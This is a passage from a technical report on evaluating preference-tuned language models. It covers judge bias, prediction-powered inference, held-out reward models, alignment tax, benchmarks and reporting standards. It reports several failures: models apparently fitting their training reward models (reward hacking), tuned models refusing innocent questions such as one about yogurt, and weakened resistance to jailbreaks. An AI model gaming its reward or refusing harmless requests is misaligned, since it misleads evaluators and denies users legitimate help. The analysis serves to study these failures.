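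Arawjo repeated the study with 300 random draws of essays to label. The corrected test found a difference in 5.0% of the draws. The uncorrected result was wrong every time, but this adds little evidence because the judge scores were the same in every draw. Arawjo also chose the four topics because their human scores were nearly equal. The demonstration is good evidence that careful validation can miss a false finding, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

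Judge bias can also hide a real improvement. In another demonstration, with synthetic data, one version of a writing assistant wrote shorter answers than the other but was better by a true difference of 1.5 points on a 25-point scale. The judge gave longer answers higher scores, so it rated the better version 0.08 points lower. After correction with 15 human labels per version, the estimated difference was 1.43 points in favour of the better version. Preference tuning often changes response length, so evaluators could easily run into this problem.

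### Prediction-powered inference

The correction in both demonstrations is prediction-powered inference, the method for combining a few human labels with a judge's scores. In the example of models A and B, the steps are:

1. The judge compares the two responses on all 1,000 prompts and prefers A on 46% of them.
2. The evaluator draws 200 of the prompts at random, and people compare the same responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. They prefer A on 112 prompts, or 56%.
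3. On those 200 prompts, the judge prefers A on 96, or 48%. Its estimated bias is 48 − 56 = −8 points.
4. The evaluator subtracts the bias from the full result, which gives 46 + 8 = 54%.
5. The evaluator widens the interval, because the bias is itself an estimate from only 200 prompts.

Write f for the judge's verdict and h for the human one, each 1 for A and 0 for B. With N prompts in all and a labelled set L of n prompts, the estimate and its standard error are

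$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in L}(h_i - f_i), \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(h)}{N} + \mathrm{Var}(h-f)\left(\frac{1}{n}-\frac{1}{N}\right)}$$

Suppose people and the judge disagree on 30 of the 200 labelled prompts, with people choosing A on 23 of them and B on 7. Var(h) is then 0.246 and Var(h − f) is 0.144, so the standard error is 2.9 points and the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 60%. The judge's raw result had a margin of only ±3.1 points, but it was centred on the wrong value. Arawjo warns that an evaluator who subtracts the bias but keeps the narrow margin will claim far more confidence than the data support.

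The correction removes B's false lead, but 200 labels are too few to establish that A is better. The human labels alone would have given 56%, with a margin of ±6.9 points, so the judge still adds some precision. An improved version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data, so that a poor judge has little influence. With this weighting, the labels are worth about as much as

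$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2(1-n/N)}$$

human labels without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. In the example ρ² is about 0.5, so the 200 labels are worth roughly 335.

A judge may only modestly reduce the number of human labels needed to show a small difference. Establishing a true win rate of 55% takes about 800 human labels without a judge, about 640 with this judge and 1,000 judged prompts, and about 400 with 10,000 judged prompts. The number would not fall much further, however many more prompts are judged.

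Random sampling matters because the judge's bias on easy or interesting cases may differ from its bias on the rest. In Arawjo's main set of simulations with random labelling, corrected versions of nine common tests had false positive rates close to 5% across 2,046 scenarios per test. Arawjo leaves win rates for future work on evalstats, but the basic method applies to any average, including a win rate, which is an average over prompts.

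The evaluator also has to keep these labels out of the judge's development and use labels from other items to develop its prompt. Someone who rewords the prompt after reading where the judge and the labels disagree has fitted the judge to the labelled items, so the bias estimated on those items will be too small.

A different problem arises if the judge matches people on all 30 labelled prompts. The formula then treats the judge as perfect, although a judge with an error rate of nearly 10% could match all 30 by chance. Arawjo suggests adding two made-up labels for each condition, with small errors in opposite directions, and disclosing them.

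Each comparison needs its own human labels because the judge's bias may differ between models. If a paper compares ten methods against a fixed opponent, labeling the same 100 prompts for each method takes 1,000 human comparisons. Researchers could save effort by applying the correction only to the two or three models their main claim depends on.

Human labels vary too. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), three teams of assessors compared a model tuned with SFT and DPO against a baseline, on about 150 prompts per team. The tuned model won 35.3%, 49.3% and 52.7% of the comparisons. The teams' preferences differed less than these win rates, because the first team was much more willing to say that both responses failed. If that verdict and an ordinary tie each count as half a win, the scores are 64%, 67% and 69%. Correcting an automatic judge against one team's labels estimates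 that team's preferences, so the result still depends on how the labellers were chosen and instructed.

### Judges related to the training data

A judge is less independent when it is related to the model that generated the training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) tested three such relationships: the judge and the data generator are the same model, one derives from the other, or they belong to the same family. Across several models and benchmarks, judges favoured models trained on data from related generators. The paper also reports that this bias is harder to detect than previously known judge biases.

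The popular set-up for testing DPO variants uses related models to label the training data and judge the results. GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 Turbo is the official judge of AlpacaEval 2. Tuning on UltraFeedback may therefore teach a model habits that the judge rates more highly than people do. All the methods trained on the same pairs share this advantage, so it casts more doubt on the claim that tuning improved the starting model than on the ranking of the methods. It could still affect the ranking if some methods instil those habits more thoroughly than others.

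In *AD4EDU* (2026), a benchmark for spoken descriptions of what appears on screen in university lectures, DPO improved the supervised model's scores from automatic judges but did not reliably improve similarity to reference texts or to the image. In direct comparisons on 150 moments from lectures, the intervals for the supervised model's win rate were 39 to 71% with one judge and 47 to 78% with another, so neither result showed that DPO was better. An automatic judge had also ranked the two outputs in each training pair, and its verdicts had proved unstable. Similarity to a reference is a crude measure of quality, but a gain that appears only in judge scores needs to be checked by people.

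### Reward models as judges

The dependence is strongest when the same reward model is used for training and evaluation. Training favors responses that score well with that model, including any it overrates.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026) checked for this in *Which Preferences to Train On?* with held-out reward models, which had played no part in training. Their method, MAESTRO, trains one model to follow weights stated in the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". They compared it with several other methods on Llama 2 7B. One of these, Rewards-in-Context (RiC), uses supervised training to teach the model to produce responses with the reward values given in the prompt.

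Lee and colleagues rescored every method's responses with different reward models. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but RiC's scores collapsed on both datasets. Lee and colleagues suggest that RiC had fitted the original reward models rather than the underlying goals of harmlessness and helpfulness.

Even under the training reward models, RiC had the lowest hypervolume of five methods on one of those datasets, BeaverTails. Hypervolume measures how much of the range of possible trade-offs between rewards a method covers. RiC scored 6.6, against 7.7 for the next lowest method and 10.6 for MAESTRO. The held-out test therefore made an already weak method look much weaker, rather than overturning a winner.

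The same check showed that, with a high weight on harmlessness, the models refused innocent questions under every method, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model gave these refusals high scores, while the held-out reward model gave them low scores. The problem didn't appear in BeaverTails, where the prompts are harmful and refusal is often right.

When two reward models disagree, the held-out one isn't automatically right. In the yogurt example, refusing was clearly a mistake, but many disagreements are harder to judge. Held-out reward models may also share errors with the training one, particularly if they were trained on similar data. Reading a few dozen of the responses on which the two disagree most is a quick way to find errors in either model.

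Another option is to add a different kind of judge. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) evaluated responses with a Skywork reward model. To check that the gains were not specific to that model, it also had GPT-4o grade responses to 100 random prompts from each of two benchmarks. A sample that small can show that a large gain disappears under the second judge, but it can't confirm a gain of a few points.

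### Arena-Hard after its judge was retired

Changing the judge can alter a published result even when the models stay the same. When Qu and colleagues rescored SimPO's released Llama 3 8B base checkpoints with GPT-4.1 in place of the retired judge, the starting model scored higher than every tuned one. The table compares their full results on both versions of the benchmark with the scores that Meng and colleagues published. SLiC-HF is an older method that combines a ranking loss with supervised training.

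| Model | v0.1, GPT-4 Turbo (%) | v0.1, GPT-4.1 (%) | Change (points) | v2.0 hard prompts, GPT-4.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (starting model) | 3.3 | 26.4 | +23.1 | 9.2 |
| CPO | 5.8 | 22.4 | +16.6 | 7.4 |
| SimPO | 23.4 | 20.1 | −3.3 | 1.8 |
| DPO | 15.9 | 16.3 | +0.4 | 2.3 |
| R-DPO | 17.2 | 14.5 | −2.7 | 1.4 |
| IPO | 17.8 | 13.4 | −4.4 | 1.4 |
| ORPO | 10.8 | 12.4 | +1.6 | 1.1 |
| KTO | 12.5 | 10.3 | −2.2 | 0.7 |
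| SLiC-HF | 6.0 | 7.7 | +1.7 | 0.5 |

The starting model and CPO come first on v2.0 as well. On v0.1, however, the other seven models moved by less than 5 points and stayed in roughly the same order, so almost all of the reversal comes from the starting model and CPO.

The jumps of 17 and 23 points are too large to be due to chance, since the new scores have 95% intervals of about 2 points either way. They also can't be due to the benchmark version, because both v0.1 columns use the same prompts and opponent. The lower scores on v2.0 probably reflect its new prompts and stronger opponent.

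The new judge may be the cause, but only if it favours something that these two models share and the other seven lack. That could be short answers. On AlpacaEval 2, length control raised the win rates of the starting model and CPO by about a third, more than for any other model in Meng and colleagues' table, which suggests that these two models gave short answers. GPT-4.1 might follow the instruction to value concise answers more strictly than the old judge did. The AlpacaEval 2 evidence is weak, though, because it comes from different prompts, and it is hard to reconcile with Meng and colleagues' remark about CPO's long responses. Answer lengths on Arena-Hard would help settle the question.

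Decoding settings or chat templates could also have changed the responses. A chat template is the fixed formatting that marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. In their account of the test, Qu and colleagues name the judge and the benchmark versions, but don't give the sampling temperature, length limit or template. A different temperature would probably have affected more than two models. A template fault could affect fewer, for example by causing only some models to keep generating text after finishing their answers.

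If such a fault lowered the starting model's original score, it would have to be specific to Arena-Hard, because that model also scored lowest on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. The new test may also contain an error. The new score of 26.4% is higher than the 22.3% that Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had tuned extensively, received from the old judge against the same opponent. Scores from different judges aren't strictly comparable, but a result this high for a lightly trained model is worth checking.

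Scoring the original responses with GPT-4.1 would help distinguish between these explanations. If the starting model's original responses also got about 26%, the judge would be the cause. If they got about 3%, the responses must have changed. This would take 1,000 judgments per model, and testing only the starting model, CPO and DPO would probably be enough.

Qu and colleagues report these results only in an appendix, because they can't reproduce the original protocol without the retired judge and the new scores may not be comparable with earlier ones. That is a good reason to keep old and new scores out of the same table, but a weaker one for leaving the benchmark out of the main evaluation, since they could have scored all the models, including their own, with GPT-4.1. Readers of only the main results would not learn that tuning appeared to make every model worse in one test.

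The evidence that SimPO beats DPO on v0.1 is stronger than the evidence that either improved on the starting model. SimPO leads DPO on v0.1 under both judges, and under GPT-4.1 their intervals don't overlap. On v2.0, DPO is slightly ahead, but the difference could be chance. The comparison with the starting model reverses between judges, and only human preferences can show which judge was closer to the truth.

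An open-weight judge avoids part of this problem because researchers can keep a copy and run it again years later, but it can still be biased. If both studies had collected human labels for a random sample of prompts, under the same instructions, they could have used prediction-powered inference to correct each judge's scores towards the same target. Readers could then have compared the scores despite the change of judge.

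## What the model may have lost

People can prefer a tuned model's answers even though the model has become worse at arithmetic, at code or at refusing dangerous requests. Researchers call such a loss the alignment tax. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) credits the term to Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model tuned with RLHF. AI safety researchers were already using the term for anything given up to make a system safe. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers, but its scores on some public language benchmarks fell, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025). Ouyang and colleagues reduced the losses by mixing pre-training data into the PPO stage.

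The size of this loss, or "tax", depends on the model, the training data and how far the training went. It can range from nothing to more than 25 points on a single benchmark.

### Why tuning can lower other abilities

Preference tuning changes the same weights that the model uses for every other task, and the DPO loss has no term for those tasks. With d for the gap between the implicit rewards, each pair moves the weights in proportion to

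$$\beta\,\sigma(-d)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big)$$

The bracketed term gives the direction of the change and sums contributions from every token in both responses. A pair with many tokens can therefore change the weights a lot even if the model learns little from it.

Kim and colleagues tested which preference pairs most reduce a model's general performance. They sorted the Helpful and Harmless data by how strongly Llama 3.1 8B Instruct already favoured one response, measured in log-probability per token, and tuned a separate copy of the model on each fifth. Tuning on the pairs where the model was closest to neutral lowered its average over five general benchmarks by 0.08 points. Tuning on the most lopsided pairs lowered it by 3.48 points and raised ranking accuracy by only 1.8 points instead of 3.3. They argue that lopsided pairs either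 exaggerate a preference the model already has or require a large change to overturn one.

Their own method keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest estimated risk. On the harmlessness half of the data, the results were:

| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B, general average (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, ranking accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5 7B, general average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 76.9 | 45.3 | 81.5 |
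| All | 71.4 | 53.9 | 80.0 |
| Random 5% | 75.8 | 52.3 | 80.8 |
| Selected 5% | 75.9 | 56.1 | 81.4 |

Training Llama on a random 5% of the data avoided nearly as much of the loss in general ability as training on the selected 5%, presumably because using so little data means far fewer updates. For Llama, selecting the data mainly improved the gain. For Qwen, it also helped preserve general ability.

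Some preference pairs teach the model to avoid good answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs written by larger Qwen models. A 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen response, and a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. Both responses became less likely during training, and the tuned models performed worse than the starting model. Geng and colleagues suspect that making two responses less likely is especially harmful when both are better than the model's own.

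Supervised training often reduces a model's existing capabilities more than DPO does. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on legal and medical data. Under matched conditions, supervised training lowered scores by an average of 12.7% relative to the starting model, and DPO by less than 3%. Geng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on responses from weaker models. Supervised training on the chosen responses lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5. Developers who run supervised training and then DPO can test the model after each stage to see which one caused a loss.

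### Which abilities to test

| Ability | How tuning could harm it | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Changed weights disturb stored facts | MMLU-Pro, PopQA |
| Reasoning and maths | Judges reward a fluent solution over a correct one | MATH, GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) |
| Code | One wrong token can break a program | HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Exact instruction following | Judges overlook a broken word limit | IFEval, FollowBench |
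| Truthfulness | Raters reward confident or agreeable errors | TruthfulQA, RAGTruth |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Pairs reward compliance | HarmBench, WildJailbreakTest |
| Help with harmless requests | Pairs reward refusal too broadly | XSTest |
| Calibration | Probabilities become too extreme | Confidence against accuracy on any multiple-choice test |
| Variety | A few responses take most of the probability | Several samples per prompt |

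Refusals of harmful requests and refusals of safe ones need separate scores, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a set of harmful requests. XSTest contains both unsafe prompts and safe prompts that look unsafe, so a single XSTest score can hide a shift between refusing safe prompts and answering unsafe ones.

A model is well calibrated if answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Tuning can worsen calibration without changing accuracy. If tuning doubles the log-odds of every answer, 70% confidence becomes 84%, but the model still picks the same answers. To check calibration, evaluators can group the answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy, using the probabilities from a multiple-choice test they have already run.

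The training objective reduces variety because its ideal solution multiplies each response's probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward. Suppose the reference model gives ten responses a probability of 10% each, and one of them has a reward 0.2 higher than the rest. The ideal model gives that response 45% of the time with β at 0.1, and 86% of the time with β at 0.05. This is harmless for a factual question, but not for someone who asks for ten story ideas. Evaluators can sample several responses per prompt and measure how much their wording and content overlap.

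Standard benchmarks can also miss large changes in abilities not listed in this table. In Thede and colleagues' tests, a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% higher on IFEval after training on legal data, but its results in other languages fell by 16.4%. DPO alone lowered some model families' results in other languages by about 9%. Thede and colleagues also count shorter answers as drift, but many users would welcome those, so a person needs to judge whether a change in style is a loss.

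### Benchmarks that are too easy, too hard or misleading

GSM8K and the original HumanEval are too easy for strong current models. In Geng and colleagues' tests, even Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct scored 90.5% on HumanEval. An easy test can still detect lost ability, since a score of 90% has plenty of room to fall, but it can't show whether the model has stopped solving hard problems. Thede and colleagues include two harder tests, SuperGPQA and LiveMathBench.

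A test can also be too hard to reveal a loss. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) reports that a Llama 3.1 8B starting model scored 28.4% on GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions. Guessing gives 25%, so the model could lose everything it knows about these questions and its score would drop by only about 3.4 points.

HumanEval's tests also let some wrong programs pass. The same Llama model scored 57.9% on HumanEval but 43.3% on HumanEval+, which runs more tests on the same problems.

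TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. When Djuhera and colleagues tuned the Llama model only on programming pairs, its TruthfulQA score rose from 46.8% to 56.2%, while its MMLU score fell by 2.3 points. Training on code is unlikely to teach a model about misconceptions, so the TruthfulQA score probably also depends on style or on how the model weighs answer options, and a rise after tuning is weak evidence of greater honesty.

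### Gains and losses in two test suites

Geng and colleagues compared two preference datasets for tuning Tülu 3 8B SFT, a model from the open post-training project Tülu 3. In the project's own dataset, GPT-4o had picked the chosen responses from the outputs of strong models. In the other, the chosen response always came from Qwen 2.5 3B and the rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They evaluated the tuned models on the project's benchmark suite with the settings of OLMES, a standard that fixes each benchmark's prompts, worked examples and scoring.

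| Test | Starting model | Tülu 3 pairs | Small-model pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.1 | 69.8 | 69.4 |
| PopQA | 29.6 | 30.3 | 31.7 |
| MATH | 31.2 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.2 | 32.8 | 36.1 |
| IFEval | 71.3 | 80.4 | 78.6 |
| BBH | 69.2 | 69.2 | 69.4 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 61.2 | 62.5 | 62.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 | 57.7 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 84.7 | 84.4 |
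| HumanEval+ | 79.8 | 80.8 | 81.7 |
| **Average of these 11** | 57.2 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| Refusal, average of 3 | 96.2 | 95.6 | 96.3 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks, average of 3 | 90.1 | 79.1 | 74.7 |
| **Safety average of these 6** | 93.2 | 87.3 | 85.5 |

HumanEval is the only one of the 11 main benchmarks on which either tuned model scored lower than before tuning. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for about a third of the rise in the average score of the model tuned on the Tülu 3 pairs, so the average partly measures preference itself.

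The serious loss is in the safety tests, which Geng and colleagues report in an appendix. The models still refused plain harmful requests, but they complied far more often with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into complying. On one set of these, Do-Anything-Now, the score fell from 87.7 to 68.7 with the Tülu 3 pairs and to 62.3 with the small-model pairs. Geng and colleagues write that tuning tends to "slightly hurt average safety", and suspect that the prompts shared by the datasets are the cause. The average across all six tests fell by 6 to 8 points, which is much smaller than the fall on Do-Anything-Now, so the average understates that loss.

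They also tuned the model on two other sets of small-model pairs. Across all four datasets, larger gains on the main suite came with larger losses of safety. Gains of 2.1, 3.9, 5.8 and 6.2 points came with losses of 0.6, 3.9, 5.9 and 7.7, respectively. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern would fit models that had moved different distances from the same starting point.

Djuhera and colleagues used 12 benchmarks from the two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard and two code tests. They tuned a Llama and a Qwen model on each of five public datasets. The programming pairs, a set called Code-Preference-Pairs, gave the most uneven results:

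| Test | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 57.9 | 70.7 | 72.7 | 84.5 |
| HumanEval+ | 43.3 | 50.6 | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.2 | 51.6 | 52.1 |
| IFEval | 72.5 | 69.9 | 68.1 | 71.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 55.0 | 45.1 | 59.2 | 59.6 |
| HellaSwag | 60.4 | 53.4 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 76.4 | 69.9 | 73.2 | 70.5 |
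| **Average of all 14** | 50.1 | 50.2 | 56.6 | 58.1 |

Eight of Llama's 14 scores fell, although its average hardly changed. The same pairs did little harm to Qwen, so a dataset that is safe for one model may harm another.

*InstructReplay* (2026), a study of factual fine-tuning, uses two measures that prevent gains from cancelling losses. The first is the average decline, with every gain counted as zero, and the second is the largest single decline. For Llama and the programming pairs, these are 2.4 and 9.9 points, while the ordinary average rises by 0.1 points.

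Gains and losses can also cancel within one benchmark, as *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) points out, because newly correct answers offset lost ones. Counting the items that went from right to wrong reveals the losses, but some of these changes are due to chance. If a model guesses at random on the same 40% of four-option questions before and after tuning, and the guesses are independent, an average of 7.5% of all items will go from right to wrong with no loss of knowledge. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) subtracts an estimate of these chance changes.

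The choice of test suite also determines which losses an evaluation can detect. The Tülu 3 preference data performed best in Djuhera and colleagues' comparison, but they ran no refusal or jailbreak tests on the tuned models. A developer who chose the data from their table would see no sign there of the drop in safety that Geng and colleagues measured.

Test settings matter as well, and a reader can't interpret a HumanEval score without knowing how many attempts the model had at each problem. Both teams tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama after Tülu 3 supervised training and DPO on the Tülu 3 pairs, though Geng and colleagues used the Tülu 3 project's released model instead of training their own. The HumanEval score rose from 57.9 to 67.2 in Djuhera and colleagues' study and fell from 86.2 to 84.7 in Geng and colleagues' study. The likely reason is that Djuhera and colleagues gave the model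 one attempt per problem, while Geng and colleagues used the Tülu 3 settings, which allow ten. DPO could produce both results if it made the model give its best solution more often but vary its attempts less. The small fall may also be chance.

### When answer format looks like ability

In Li's OXRL study, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, before further training, scored 62.9% on GSM8K with flexible extraction, which looks for a number anywhere in the response. It scored 10.69% with strict matching, which accepts an answer only in the prescribed format. The model could solve most of the problems but rarely wrote the answer in that format.

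| 3-billion-parameter model | Strict matching (%) | Flexible extraction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.7 | 62.9 |
| SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 |
| DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 |
| SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 |

DPO raised the model's score by 6 points under strict matching but lowered it by 20 points under flexible extraction. Reporting only the strict score would present a probable loss of mathematical ability as a gain, though each figure comes from a single run.

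Flexible extraction also makes mistakes. SimPO's 7-billion-parameter model scored 85.8% with strict matching but 81.0% with flexible extraction. A correct answer in the right format can fail the flexible test only if the program extracts a different number, for example from text the model wrote after its answer. Such errors could account for part of the 20-point fall, and reading fifty of the responses that changed from right to wrong would show how much.

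Both scores use the same responses, so reporting both takes almost no extra work. The strict score still matters if another program has to read the model's output. Thede and colleagues treat format as a separate ability and report the share of responses that a program can parse.

### What three general benchmarks can show

Li also tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. The tuned models averaged between 59.01% and 59.48% across the three benchmarks, compared with 59.30% for the starting model. Li concludes that no method degrades general capabilities.

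The result supports a narrower claim, since all three benchmarks are multiple-choice. The standard software scores them by comparing the probabilities of the given options, so the model never writes an answer. A model that had started to ramble, refuse or ignore instructions could get the same score. Li notes that code and instruction following were not tested, and the comparison also leaves out safety, calibration and variety.

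Li's training was also narrow, and the short runs on maths problems probably changed the model little. These three benchmarks can detect a loss when training causes one, as they did for Djuhera and colleagues' Llama model, whose scores fell by 6 to 10 points. Li's result therefore describes one mild form of training and is little evidence about preference tuning on broader or less familiar data.

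A small average change can also hide larger changes on individual benchmarks, which have too few questions to show whether those changes are real. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored 0.95 points lower than the starting model on WinoGrande and 0.77 points lower on ARC-Challenge. These drops may be due to chance, but the results don't rule out a real loss.

### Non-inferiority tests

An ordinary significance test assumes that nothing changed, and a small benchmark with noisy results will usually provide too little evidence to reject that assumption. A non-inferiority test, which comes from clinical trials, instead assumes that the model has lost at least some amount fixed in advance, called the margin. The evaluator can claim that the model retained its ability only if the data rule out a loss that large.

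Suppose accuracy falls from 60% to 59% on 1,000 items, and 80 items change outcome. Then 45 went from right to wrong and 35 from wrong to right. With b for the first number, c for the second and n for all items, the change and its standard error are

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

This gives a change of −1 point with a standard error of 0.89 and a 95% interval from about −2.8 to +0.8 points. The difference is not significant in an ordinary paired test (p = 0.26). But the interval includes −2, so a 2-point loss remains possible, and the model fails a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin, though it would pass with a 3-point margin.

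The evaluator therefore has to choose the margin before seeing the result. A developer of a maths tutor might accept a loss of 3 points in coding but only 1 in arithmetic.

The next table gives the smallest margin that each benchmark can support with 80% power if tuning has no true effect on the score. This margin depends on the share of items whose outcome changes, which is 8% in the example above.

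| Benchmark | Items | Smallest margin, 8% of items change | Smallest margin, 20% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 6.2 points | 9.8 points |
| IFEval | 541 | 3.4 points | 5.4 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 2.2 points | 3.4 points |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.7 points | 1.1 points |

HumanEval is too small to support a claim that coding ability fell by less than 5 points. Evaluators can combine it with other code tests. They can also average several attempts per problem, which reduces the noise but doesn't add new problems.

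A developer can claim that a model lost nothing across ten benchmarks only if it passes all ten. If each test has 80% power and the results are independent, an unharmed model will pass all of them only about 11% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes roughly twice as many items per benchmark. A developer with a limited budget does better to name the three or four abilities that matter most and test those properly.

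The test covers one tuned model, so a claim that a training method preserves ability again needs several training runs.

### Drift from the reference model

The KL divergence from the reference model measures how far tuning has moved the model's behaviour:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

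To estimate the KL divergence, the evaluator samples responses from the tuned model, computes each response's log-probability under both models, and averages the difference. If the log-probabilities average −80 under the tuned model and −100 under the reference model, the estimate is 20. The divergence is zero if tuning has not changed the model. Because it adds up over tokens, it tends to be higher for longer responses, so it is useful to report a per-token figure alongside the total.

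A model has to drift to improve, so drift alone doesn't mean the model has lost anything. Measuring drift also can't replace testing the model's abilities. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of K on a benchmark's prompts limits the change in accuracy to √(K/2). Guaranteeing a change of less than 2 percentage points would require K to be below 0.0008, far less than tuning normally produces. And a low KL divergence on chat prompts doesn't show that the model behaves as before on code.

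Measuring a model's distance from the reference model is mainly useful for comparing methods fairly. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that staying close to the reference model helps prevent reward hacking, where the model exploits errors in the reward. If the model drifts too far, the measured reward still rises while real quality falls, which is called over-optimization. The falling win rates of Chen and colleagues' DPO models are an example.

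A method can therefore look better just because its settings let it move further, or worse because they let it move too far. Suppose two methods have these win rates against the starting model:

| KL divergence | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 58% |
| 10 | 60% | 62% |
| 20 | 63% | 61% |

A paper that compared A at a KL divergence of 20 with B at 5 would report A ahead by 5 points. But B is ahead by 2 points when both are at 5 or both are at 10. Only the whole curve shows that B gains more from a small change and A gains more from a large one.

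Giving both methods the same β doesn't solve this, because the resulting models can still drift by different amounts. For example, Kim and colleagues trained one model on their full dataset and another on a random 5% of it, so the first had far more training in which to drift. SimPO's loss has no reference model, but an evaluator can still measure the trained model's KL divergence from the starting model.

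A model's losses, like its gains, depend on how far it drifts from the original. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes a method for adjusting the strength of alignment. Raising the strength from 0 to 2 on Qwen2.5 7B increased TruthfulQA from 56.4% to 61.1% but lowered GSM8K from 82.2% to 65.5%. The paper calls the drop in reasoning slight, which fits its Llama results (57.0% to 54.7%) but not Qwen's loss of nearly 17 points. Thede and colleagues saw a similar trade-off with supervised training, where blending the tuned weights with the original ones reduced the losses but also the gains on legal tasks.

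Equal KL divergence is still an imperfect basis for comparison. A harmless new habit, such as opening every answer with the same phrase, can raise the divergence, while a rare but dangerous change may barely affect it. Plotting the gain against the measured loss of ability avoids this problem. Kim and colleagues made this plot for five values of β from 0.01 to 0.5 and report that their selected pairs gave the best trade-off across the range. The plot shows only the abilities the evaluator tested, so it works best alongside the KL curve.

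Researchers who have already searched over β have most of the models they need for either plot. Checkpoints saved during a run add more points without further training. Estimating the KL takes only a few hundred sampled responses and one pass through each model to score them.

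## What a reporting standard should require

A reporting standard lists what researchers must state with their results. Several organizations publish such standards for AI evaluations, but none covers the conventions that most affect preference-tuning results, such as how ties are scored or which model the tuned model is compared against.

### Existing rules

The checklist from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has the most force over researchers because the organisers reject papers that omit it. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable when asked whether they describe their data splits and settings, report error bars and disclose the compute they used. A "no" with a good justification isn't grounds for rejection. The questions have to suit every kind of machine learning, so they don't mention judges, opponents or ties. Authors can also put the requested details in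 an appendix, as *SimPO*, a 2024 NeurIPS paper, does with its standard deviations.

Model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, are short documents released with a model that describe its intended uses, data, metrics and known limitations. Most developers publish them by custom rather than obligation. A card describes one finished model, so it has no natural place for the baselines, failed settings and repeated runs behind a claim about a training method.

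In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, AI 800-2, on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST took comments until the end of March. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that adoption is voluntary and that the main readers are technical staff who evaluate AI systems. The draft's introduction, as quoted in a comment from Princeton University, says the focus is on using evaluations "to measure model capabilities". Preference tuning mostly changes which of several possible answers a model gives, so capability benchmarks capture only part of its effect. A separate NIST document on statistics, AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on similar questions.

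NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) is an outline that covers models as well as datasets. At that stage, NIST was still asking readers which items should be required, recommended or informative.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the AI 800-2 draft. The network, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, advises outside evaluators to score every model with the same criteria and graders, check automatic scores against human judgments on a representative sample, and record each change to prompts or rubrics. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results or how to test how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also does not cover comparisons between training methods, because it concerns finished models. The network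 cites a stronger rule in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires model evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility. That code applies to the companies that sign it, not to academic authors.

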